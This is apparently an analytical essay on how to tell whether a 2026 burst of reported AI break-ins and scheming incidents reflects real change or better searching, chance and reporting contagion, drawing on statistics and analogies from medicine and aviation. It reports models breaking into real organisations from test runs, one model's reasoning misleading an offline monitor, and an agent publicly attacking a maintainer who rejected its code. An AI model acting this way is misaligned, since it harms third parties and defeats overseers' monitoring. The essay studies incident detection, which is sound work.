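Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and three incidents in 141,006 is about 1 in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but one counts runs and the other counts incidents, and both rest on very few events. An exact 95% Poisson interval shows how much chance could have affected each rate. If the true rate were at the upper end of the interval, a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower end, a count this high or higher would be equally rare.

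| Unit | Count | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Incidents | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |

The interval for incidents spans a factor of 14. The interval for runs is narrower, but it treats the six runs as independent even though four of them used the same test with the same badly chosen company name. The wider interval is safer to use, though it may still be too narrow because all three incidents involved test environments from the same supplier.

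The denominator is useful because Anthropic limited it to runs that could have reached the internet. Adding a million runs on sealed machines would have lowered the rate to 1 in 190,000 without making Claude any less likely to break into a real company when it had the chance. Counting both kinds of run can also create a false trend. If the share of runs with a route to the internet grew from 10% to 50%, the rate across all runs would rise fivefold even if the models behaved the same.

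Rates vary enormously with the conditions, even among runs that can reach the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the rate was about 1 run in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and counted a broader range of actions. A pooled average would not be accurate for either set of runs.

For a forecaster, the most important detail missing from Anthropic's figure is the period it covers. In a letter to the company's chief executive on September 2, the US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had still not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. All three incidents happened between April and July 2026, but Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so the runs could stretch over 18 months. If the runs were spread evenly over that time and the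 incident rate never changed, the chance of all three incidents falling in the last four months would be about 1%, so their timing would be good evidence of a rising rate. If 90% of the runs had taken place since April, the chance would be 73%, and the timing would be almost no evidence of a rising rate.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, the company disclosed the fourth, from January. That incident came from records outside the original search of 141,006 runs, so a forecaster who adds it to the count must also add the runs in those records to the denominator.

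In other fields, adding a denominator has changed what can be inferred from incident counts. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of self-driving incidents in the database was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the rate per million miles fell. The fall was small enough to be noise, but it raised the possibility that the cars were becoming safer, which the count alone did not show.

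### Testing whether chance explains the burst

A month with four or more near misses is weaker evidence that something has changed if the forecaster picked the month after seeing the counts. Suppose near misses follow a Poisson process and average one a month. The chance of four or more in a month named in advance is 0.019, or about 1 in 53. The chance that at least one month in a year has four or more is 1 − (1 − 0.019)¹², or about 0.21. The second figure is usually the relevant one, because forecasters rarely name the month in advance and instead notice a bad month, then ask how unlikely it was.

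Statisticians call this mistake the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that changing the boundaries of an area can create or hide a cluster of disease. Changing the dates can do the same. Four incidents between July 16 and August 14 form a cluster that disappears when the forecaster counts by calendar month.

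The scan statistic corrects for this. An analyst slides a window of fixed length across the whole period, records the largest number of events it ever contains, and works out how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large. The table applies this method to near misses that average one a month.

| Where the forecaster looks | Chance of finding four or more near misses |
|---|---|
| One month named in advance | 0.019 |
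| Any calendar month in a year | 0.21 |
| Any month-long window in a year, starting on any day | 0.43 |
| Any calendar month in a year, in any of ten separate categories | 0.90 |

With a sliding window, the chance falls to about 0.03 only at six near misses in a month. The last row assumes that each category, such as a type of incident or a developer, averages one near miss a month. Someone who watches ten such categories will nearly always see a cluster in at least one of them.

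These figures still assume a steady Poisson process, but real counts are usually overdispersed, meaning they vary more than that process allows. For example, testing may come in waves before a new model's release. The negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter for this additional variation. If the average stays at one a month but the variance is two instead of one, the chance of four or more in a given month rises from 0.019 to 0.063, and the chance of this happening in at least one month of the year rises from 0.21 to 0.54. Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model for deepfake incidents. Under one of their settings, a monthly average of ten incidents would have a standard deviation of about 13, compared with about three for a Poisson process. Estimating the extra variation requires a long record, which doesn't yet exist for AI break-ins.

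Health agencies have decades of experience testing clusters that people had already noticed. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues reviewed 428 state and federal investigations of suspected residential cancer clusters since 1990 in *Cancer clusters in the USA* (2012). The investigations covered 567 types of cancer that had worried residents, and investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of them, or 13%. They linked three of these to a suspected environmental exposure, with varying certainty, and only one investigation found a clear cause. The CDC had earlier investigated 108 reported clusters between 1961 and 1982, looking for a virus behind them, and found no clear cause.

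This record is a good reason to test for chance early, but it is a poor guide to how often AI clusters will turn out to have a cause. Causes of cancer clusters are hard to find because cancer can take decades to appear, people move in the meantime, and nobody records all their exposures. Goodman and colleagues note that investigations of infectious disease clusters have a much better record, and that clusters among people with the same occupation, such as asbestos workers, have been more informative. AI incidents are more like these because the models leave logs. Anthropic needed only days to trace its three incidents to an open internet connection.

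Chance alone is a weak explanation for the incidents of 2026. With the Hugging Face intrusion moved to July, Bouke's list has six dated events in the 15 months from January 2025 to March 2026, or 0.4 a month. At that rate, we would expect 1.6 events in the four months from April to July, but the list has 13. The chance that a Poisson process with the earlier rate would produce 13 events in any four-month window over the whole period is less than one in a million. Six events are too few to estimate the earlier rate precisely, and it could have been as high as 0.87 a month. Even at that rate, the chance is only about 0.2%.

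The result depends much more on whether the 13 events are separate. If only six remained after merging those that share a fault, and the earlier rate stayed at 0.4 a month, the chance of a cluster that large somewhere in the period would be about 8%. The earlier rate may also be too low if companies tested or searched less then.

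## Testing whether more was found because more was searched

More thorough searching could plausibly explain the incidents of 2026, which chance explains poorly. Anthropic's disclosures allow the best test of this explanation because the company described what it searched and what it found each time.

### Anthropic's searches

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. After the others ended, it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a run), according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs and found the first three incidents within a day.

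Anthropic had left much of the searching to AI agents so that it could disclose quickly, and the agents missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Staff came across this set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's wide search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

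### How much went unnoticed before July

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the four incidents when they happened, even though a public registry had removed Claude's malicious package. The wide search should also have found any equally severe incident that staff already knew about, but it found no such incident, so before July the company had noticed zero of the four known incidents this severe.

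Four misses are consistent with a wide range of values for the detection probability, d. If each incident had an independent 20% chance of being noticed, all four would go unnoticed 41% of the time. Even at 50%, this would happen 6% of the time. The incidents all took place in one supplier's tests, so they were not independent and narrow the range less than four independent misses would.

Anthropic's procedures are more informative. Suppose the company reviewed 10% of its transcripts. Even perfect reviews would have caught only about 10% of the incidents that took place in a single run. Claude Opus 4.7's incident, which was spread over four runs, would have had at most a 34% chance of appearing in the sample.

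When d is this low, a lack of reported break-ins is only weak evidence of safety. If d is 10%, there is a 66% chance that four break-ins would all go unnoticed, so hearing of none favours zero break-ins over four by only about 1.5 to 1. A forecaster should not have taken the lack of reports from Anthropic in the first half of 2026 as a sign that its models rarely broke into real systems.

Look-back searches explain only part of the rise in disclosures. They produced at least five of the 17 disclosures that Bouke counted for July to September, namely Anthropic's four incidents and the Australian portal incident. Removing these leaves 12 disclosures in three months, compared with two in the previous six months. Some of the 12 may also have come from searches, but OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's incident did not.

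### Sorting incidents by event date

Sorting Bouke's list by event date removed its false peak in September, because searching harder cannot change when an incident happened. This check can use only the date each incident happened, and that date must be reliable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists it as one of three dates that the AI Incident Database stores separately; the others are when a news report about the incident appeared and when someone submitted that report.

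Counts of near misses by event date are comparable across periods only if the search covered each period equally well. Suppose a company has one near miss a month and keeps all its logs for six months but only a third of its older ones. A perfect search of the past year's surviving logs would find six near misses in the recent half and two in the earlier half, so the rate would seem to have tripled even though it was constant.

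Anthropic's wide search comes closer to equal coverage than anything else in the public record, because the company applied one method to a very large collection of transcripts. The search found one break-in from January and three from between April and July. As with the 141,006 runs, a forecaster would need to know how the runs were spread over time to infer a trend from these counts.

### Correcting recent months for reporting delay

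Incident counts sorted by event date are still too low for recent months because some incidents have yet to surface. Nowcasting estimates how many are missing. The simplest method, which the hackathon project used for unfinished years, divides the number of incidents known so far by the share that has usually surfaced by that point.

Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, tested a more elaborate model on data breaches. They gave it only what was known at the end of 2022 and compared its estimates with the number that had surfaced within a year. They report the results as insurance costs, at $4.35 million per breach, which convert to these counts:

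| Month of breach, 2022 | Known by end of December | Model's estimate | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 123 | 140 | 140 |
| September | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December | 155 | 265 | 272 |

Breaches rose slightly between June and November, as the model estimated, although in December 2022 they seemed to have fallen by 42%. The model was less accurate for September, predicting 22 too many breaches.

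Counts of AI incidents are harder to correct for reporting delays because the delays vary so much. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, but a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. There is very little data on break-ins and similar incidents. Of the seven from 2026 whose discovery dates are roughly known, two became public within a month.

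The simple method fails when no incidents have surfaced, because zero divided by any share is still zero. A forecaster can instead work out how many incidents might have stayed hidden. If each incident has a two-in-seven chance of surfacing within a month, there is a 7% chance that eight incidents would all stay hidden. The zero for August in Bouke's list was therefore poor evidence that the month was quiet.

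Nowcasting also relies on stable reporting delays, and these are likely to change during a burst. Suppose a quarter of incidents used to surface within a month, but better monitoring has raised this to three quarters. If six incidents are known from last month, the old share gives an estimate of 24 instead of eight. A one-off look-back search can cause a similar error, because it adds many long delays to the record and makes slow disclosure look normal. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes a method that estimates the rate and the delays together and lets both vary with circumstances. A few dozen AI incidents are too few to fit such a flexible model reliably.

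Even an accurate nowcast covers only incidents that will eventually be reported. Xu and colleagues, for instance, left out breaches that took more than a year to surface. If nobody would have noticed Anthropic's four incidents without the look-back search, correcting for reporting delays could not have revealed them.

### Planting known cases to measure detection

The most direct way to measure d is to hide known cases among the records and see how many a search finds. Software testers call this error seeding. If a developer plants transcripts of 100 break-ins and the search finds 80, d is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. If the same search finds 12 real incidents, the true number is probably about 15.

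To test whether near misses have become more common, the developer should plant cases in both last year's records and this year's. If the search finds 80% of the planted cases in each year, a difference in detection cannot explain why it finds more real incidents in one year than in the other.

The location of the planted cases matters as much as their number. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it never covered the relevant transcripts. Planting cases only in the 141,006 runs it covered would not have exposed the gap, and would have made d look too high. Someone outside the search team should therefore spread the cases across all the company's records before the team decides where to look. The planted cases also need to be as hard to spot as real incidents, which is difficult when there are so few real ones to copy.

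Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. It ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through an offline monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterward. The monitor would have caught two of the incidents, but probably not the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had written that the internet it could reach was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

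Two out of three is consistent with a d anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. But the company built them in response to these incidents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The Mythos 5 result shows that d can depend on how a model explains its actions. A new model could therefore change d even if the developer doesn't change its monitoring. If the new model misbehaves more but explains its actions more convincingly, the number of incidents found could stay level while the true number rises.

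The wide search was also a test of this kind, because it covered four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. It found all four, but a search that catches only 70% of incidents would find all four 24% of the time. The result is encouraging but does not rule out another severe incident or two in the same records.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. The same method, known as capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents two searches have both missed. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, is:

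estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents that each search found, and m is the number that both found. Suppose one team searches transcripts and finds 12 near misses, while another searches network logs and finds 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is (13 × 11) / 9 − 1, or about 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is still missing.

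Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its wide search found four, with three in common. The estimated total is (4 × 5) / 4 − 1 = 4, which implies that no incidents remain to be found. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the estimate were certain.

The calculation cannot show how many incidents were missed here because the two searches were not independent. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the wide search, and it started that search by looking for signs of internet access, which all four had in common. AI models also did much of the reading in both searches. When the second search finds everything the first one did, m equals n₁ and the formula reduces to n₂, so the estimate would be four no matter how many incidents both searches missed.

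Using separate teams does not guarantee that their searches are independent. If some incidents are much easier to spot than others, both teams will find the obvious ones, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the teams search different places, for example if one searches mostly evaluations and the other mostly training runs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar error in an attempt to count citations by extracting them both by label and by name. Authors tended to use one or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, and this small overlap inflated the estimate.

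*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents in runs where the true number of actions was known. Two programs replayed agents' recorded work while Theodoro shut down and restarted the software that collected the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97%. This falls to 90% if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded are counted as misses.

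That success depended on a different kind of evidence. Besides two sets of activity logs, Theodoro used a record of the final state of the system the agents had changed. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs. Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

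For break-ins, the closest equivalent to a final-state record is evidence from the affected organisations, such as their server logs. This evidence does not depend on how a model describes its own actions. But the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so someone would have to search their logs too.

Repeated findings within a single search offer another clue. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) reports that the chance of a program's next user meeting a bug that testers have not seen is, on average, no greater than the share of test reports that describe a bug nobody else reported. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, with four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident and one in each of the other three. By this method, the chance that the next break-in under the same conditions would be of a new kind is at most 3 in 7,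 or 43%.

Capture-recapture suggested that Anthropic had found everything in past runs, but this method can't rule out a substantial chance that future runs will reveal something new. Seven runs are too few to settle either question. The bound also holds only on average. When Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated 25 reports of 20 equally common bugs, it was high enough only 53% of the time.

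### Models of underreported counts

Statisticians can also model the search and the events together. The Poisson-logistic model uses one equation for the near-miss rate, λ, and another for the chance, p, that a near miss enters the record:

log(λ) = a₀ + a₁x

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁w

Here p is d × r from the earlier report-counting formula. The variable x, such as whether models can reach the internet, affects how often near misses happen. The variable w, such as the share of transcripts a company reviews, affects how many of them people find and report. The second equation is logistic, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Expected reports are N × λ × p.

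Stoner and colleagues used this approach to estimate unrecorded tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. They expected the disease to vary with factors such as unemployment and crowded housing. They used the share of patients who started treatment within a day as a sign of how well local health services found cases. A case was about two-thirds as likely to be recorded in regions where this share was below 10% as in regions where it was above 90%. The model implied that tens of thousands of cases a year might be missing from the record.

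Here too, the counts alone cannot identify both a₀ and b₀, so the total depended on outside estimates of Brazil's detection rate. Those estimates were also uncertain, with an interval of 73% to 99% for 2013. Stoner and colleagues allowed for even more uncertainty because their simulations showed that a confident but wrong starting estimate produces intervals that often miss the true value.

The quality of this outside information determines how useful the correction is. Suppose a developer has ten recorded near misses. If p is between 73% and 99%, the true number is between about 10 and 14. If p is between 5% and 50%, the true number is between 20 and 200. In Stoner and colleagues' simulations, adding some complete counts reduced the uncertainty more than starting with a more confident estimate of p. For AI, this suggests that searching one month's records exhaustively would help more than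 asking experts to guess d.

The analyst also has to decide which equation each variable belongs in, because fitting the statistical model does not determine this. Releasing a new AI model could raise λ if the new model is more capable, and d if staff watch new models more closely. An analyst who included the release only in the equation for λ would mistake better monitoring for greater danger.

### An outcome that searching cannot change

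Outsiders rarely have good information about d. They can instead look at an outcome that would become more common if the danger grew, but that people would record no matter how hard anyone searched. South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows how this works.

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999 that did not cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans became widespread and many people had their thyroids checked as well. In *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014), Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate remained stable. They attributed the rise to overdiagnosis, in which screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. If dangerous thyroid cancer had become 15 times more common, deaths should also have risen, unless treatment had improved enough to offset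 the increase.

Other evidence supports their explanation. *A decade of thyroidology* reports that Ahn and colleagues also found more diagnoses where screening was more common. Diagnoses then fell from 115 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015 as concern about overdiagnosis spread, and *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found no matching change in deaths. That study also used lung cancer and stroke as comparisons. People with high incomes had lower rates of both, but more thyroid screening and more thyroid cancer diagnoses.

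However, deaths are a slow and imperfect check. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018, and raises the possibility that doctors had overlooked some high-risk patients. Searching can also change the outcome, because people treat what they find. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a break-in may fix the fault that allowed it and so prevent later harm.

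In the AI record, the nearest equivalent to deaths is break-ins that victims detect themselves, as Hugging Face did in July. A developer's search of its own transcripts does not affect whether a victim's security team detects a break-in. If developers find three times as many break-ins while victims detect the same number as before, better searching is the likelier explanation. If both numbers triple, break-ins have probably become more common, although this could be because agents are doing more work.

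The strength of this test depends on how often victims catch intrusions. Suppose they normally catch ten a quarter and still catch ten after the developers' count has tripled. That result is about 8,000 times as likely if the true number of break-ins is unchanged as if it has tripled. If victims normally catch one a quarter and still catch one, the result is only about 2.5 times as likely. The record for 2026 is much closer to the second case. Victims may also have started looking harder after the news about Hugging Face, which would make their count a less reliable comparison.

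The severity of the newly found cases is also informative. The extra cancers in South Korea were mostly small and low-risk, whereas Anthropic's look-back searches uncovered four break-ins at real organisations. Better searching explains why these were found when they were, but the break-ins were still real. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October were much milder, as one would expect if its earlier searches had already found most of the severe ones. Laboratories widened their monitoring in autumn 2026, so later counts will rise even if near misses become no more common. If a company has already searched its old records thoroughly, a run of new and severe break-ins would be much harder to attribute to searching.

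## Testing whether one report prompted others

Look-back searches account for at least five of the 17 disclosures that Bouke counted between July and September 2026. Publicity may have prompted some of the others. Reporting contagion works mainly by raising the reporting probability, r, so it can make a burst of reports look like a burst of incidents.

### How one report leads to another

News of one incident makes people look for similar ones. Journalists call other companies, as the *Wall Street Journal* did before Google disclosed Gemini's intrusions. Users post screenshots of odd agent behaviour that they would once have ignored.

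A company also has less to lose by disclosing a break-in after a rival has, because the first to admit one gets most of the bad publicity. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport lists the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in order and jokes that Meta was "perhaps not wanting to be left out". That is a guess about Meta's motives.

Some new reports contain no new incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor that covers a news story about another project's monthly total. Anyone adding up the monitor's entries would count that total as one more incident. Separate registers can also receive the same case. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%, which duplicated reports from other sources.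 The FAA could match these because it kept them in one database. Nobody matches AI incidents reported to different governments in this way.

New legal duties can cause a burst on a date known in advance:

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | January 2026 |
| White House demand | AI developers disclose incidents involving their models immediately | October 2026 |
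| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Failure First's *Threat Horizon Q2 2026* (2026) gives the New York date. The EU dates reflect a postponement described in the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). A separate EU duty to report serious incidents has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

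These reporting duties explain little of the summer's burst. California's law was already in force during the quiet first half of the year, and companies report to the state in confidence. New York's law had not taken effect, and the EU's duties, like most of California's, apply only after harm has occurred.

After October, the number of reports could rise several times over without any change in how the models behave. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force has put a defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October. It counts an agent's significant uninstructed actions as an incident if they compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it has a separate category for near misses. Companies that follow the guidance will report many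 events they would previously have kept to themselves.

Reporting rules can also discourage reports. Wei and Heim warn that companies will hold back from a voluntary system if the agency running it can fine them. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. A forecaster should therefore note when each rule takes effect and compare the companies it covers with those it doesn't, without assuming that the number of reports will rise.

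### Comparing incidents with related posts

The number of posts about AI misbehaviour can serve as a baseline for the number of incidents reported on social media. If people are posting more only because the subject has become popular, both numbers should grow by about the same factor.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used this method in *Scheming in the wild* on posts from the social network X. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with the intentions of its users or developers, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, included words suggesting scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat.

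A language model discarded about 95% of the posts as irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored it out of 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Many of the 895 posts that scored at least 5 described the same events. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

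Most were minor compared with the summer's break-ins. The scorer gave 516 of them a 5 and only one an 8. In that case, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of software rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking the volunteer.

The table compares the first and last 32 days of the study.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
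| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last 32 days instead of 319. The share of screened posts that described a credible incident nearly tripled, from 1 in 479 to 1 in 168. Greater interest in the subject does not explain that part of the rise.

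A change in grading standards is also unlikely to explain it, because the same model scored all the posts. In a test on 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. Chance is even less likely. A standard test on the daily counts gave odds of about five in a trillion, but it assumes that the days are independent, which they wouldn't be if one report prompted others.

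Even so, the near-tripling does not measure how much more often AI systems scheme. It could reflect a higher near-miss rate, λ, or more use of agents, which raises exposure, N. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both, and add that people may have become more likely to post good evidence. That would raise the number of credible incidents more than the number of related posts. For example, if 10% of the users who saw an incident posted a clear screenshot in October and 29% did so in March, that alone would account for the near-tripling.

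This adjustment can also overcorrect. A real increase in scheming would give people more to talk about, so some of the growth in related posts may result from the incidents themselves. Dividing by those posts would then remove part of the rise the analyst is trying to measure. Negative posts about AI in general are less affected by this problem, but they also track the number of people watching for scheming less closely. Comparing against them leaves a larger unexplained rise, of almost four times.

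Screenshots of ordinary mistakes by AI agents, such as broken code the agent didn't try to hide, would be a closer comparison, because people post them from the same tools and with the same kind of evidence. If these had also tripled as a share of screened posts, the likely explanation would be heavier use of agents or better evidence. The case for a real change in behaviour would be much stronger if their share had stayed level.

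### The count for July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues work, now runs this kind of monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026.

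The comparison with June exaggerates the rise because June was below average. Its count must have been a little over 150, while the average for the year was about 200 a month. July's count was roughly level with the 319 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found between February 9 and March 12. These counts therefore show a drop in early summer and a recovery in July, but no clear growth since the winter.

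The timing of that recovery is what we would expect from contagion, since the news about Hugging Face broke on July 16. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out that the Observatory can count an incident only after someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of the people who posted were software developers, who would have been among the first to hear the news.

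Daily counts would provide a simple test. If June's pace of about five incidents a day had continued until July 15, the rest of the month would have needed about 14 a day to reach 300. A jump of that size in mid-July would suggest that the news caused the increase, while a steady climb from early July would suggest another cause, such as greater use of agents. The monthly total is consistent with either pattern. Neither news report gives the number of related posts for July, which would show how far attention had risen.

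### Choosing a comparison series for the break-ins

A poor comparison series can be worse than none. The OECD says on its incident monitor that coverage of AI incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean incidents are becoming less important, or only that journalists are writing more about AI companies' finances. Financial news has little to do with how often AI agents break into systems, so dividing incident coverage by all AI news could hide a real increase in break-ins.

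The AI Incident Database is a somewhat better match because it covers only incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. The 362 incidents recorded for 2025 average about 90 a quarter, so the general count had risen by around 60%. Disclosures on Bouke's list rose far more, from two in six months to 17 in three. The periods overlap only in July, and the database adds some incidents long after they happen, but general interest in AI incidents seems to have had far too little influence to explain the burst of break-in reports.

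Interest in break-ins specifically could still explain a lot. A journalist who has just covered Hugging Face will ask other companies about break-ins, not deepfakes. Drug regulators have studied this kind of narrow effect for decades.

### Drug side effects after safety alerts

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that a drug may have a side effect, doctors and patients may start reporting cases they would otherwise have ignored. Researchers call this stimulated reporting. Regulators use these reports to judge how dangerous a drug is, so an alert could prompt reports that seem to confirm it.

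In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined 100 drugs that had received an FDA alert. They compared the number of reports in the two quarters before the alert with the number in the two quarters after. For 43 of the drugs, they repeated the comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one.

Reports rose by at least half for seven of the 43 drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham alert, so a rise of that size after a real alert is not good evidence that the alert stimulated reporting. The median change was 1% after real alerts and 9% after sham ones. Hoffman and colleagues found clear effects for a few drugs but concluded that alerts do not significantly affect most reporting.

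However, the sham dates were an imperfect baseline. Over a full year, reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts rose by a median of 59% after sham alerts and fell by 5% after real ones. The year after a sham alert was the year before the real one, when reports of the problem were probably already accumulating. A real alert would then have had to raise reports above an unusually high level to show any effect. Alerts can also lead doctors to prescribe less of a drug, which leaves fewer side effects to report. Stimulated reporting could therefore be more common than the comparison suggests.

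Hoffman and colleagues also list earlier studies that did find an effect, usually for one drug or a small group. In Italy, three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. After an alert about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown linked to other statins. Another study found that warnings about statins increased reports of the side effects named in the warnings, but not reports of side effects in general.

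The results differ partly because researchers tend to study single drugs when they already suspect an effect, while Hoffman and colleagues averaged over many alerts that most people never heard of. OpenAI's announcement was closer to the cerivastatin alert, because it was major news and named a specific problem that other companies could look for in their own systems. The average drug alert is therefore a poor guide to how much contagion to expect after OpenAI's announcement, though the sham alerts show that reports often rise without any trigger.

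Reports of other kinds of incident can rule out a general rise in attention, as reports of other side effects did for the cholesterol drugs. They cannot distinguish narrow contagion from a real increase in break-ins, because either would raise reports of break-ins alone. The timing of reports is more useful for that. A drug does not become more dangerous on the day of an alert, and OpenAI's announcement did not change how other companies' models had behaved in the spring, so a sudden jump in reports just after the news is more likely to be contagion.

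### Air traffic errors in 2010

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2010, the FAA recorded 1,887 operational errors, in which air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close together, up 53% from 1,234 the year before. The FAA had recently introduced a programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and the agency attributed most of the increase to better reporting.

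The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, describes the causes as unclear in *Air Traffic Control Safety Oversight* (2011). Lowy, in *Watchdog*, reported that the inspector general had also raised the possibility that the FAA had placed many inexperienced controllers at some of its busiest facilities.

In February 2013, the auditors concluded that part of the increase was real. Jansen (2013), in *Watchdog*, reports that the auditor in charge, Jeffrey Guzzetti, pointed to the FAA's automated error-detection system, which had also recorded an increase. That system measures the distance between aircraft, so a promise by managers not to punish anyone does not make it more likely to record a mistake.

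An automated count can also give a rough idea of how much of a rise is real. If automatic detections had gone up by 30% while all reported errors went up by 53%, better reporting would account for a rise of about 18% (1.53 / 1.30 ≈ 1.18). This works only if the automated system covered the same airspace with the same settings in both years. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) notes that the FAA credited new automated programmes as well as voluntary ones for the rise. Errors found by newly installed equipment reflect better detection, so only counts from the older equipment could serve as a comparison.

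The increase also varied widely between facilities. AIN's *DOT Report* (2013) gives figures for several, including one in Southern California where errors rose from 33 to 189, almost a quarter of the national increase. The Japan Times' *U.S. air traffic control errors spike* (2013) reports a 95% rise at the facility that handles flights into Washington's three main airports. An analyst could check whether controllers at these facilities adopted the new programme earlier than those elsewhere. Earlier adoption would support the FAA's explanation, while similar adoption everywhere would point to local safety problems.

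Even with access to the FAA's records, the auditors didn't reach their conclusion until almost two and a half years after the end of that fiscal year. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has also complained that changes to reporting procedures make trends in air safety hard to assess. A forecaster who expects to know what caused the AI burst within a few months is probably being optimistic.

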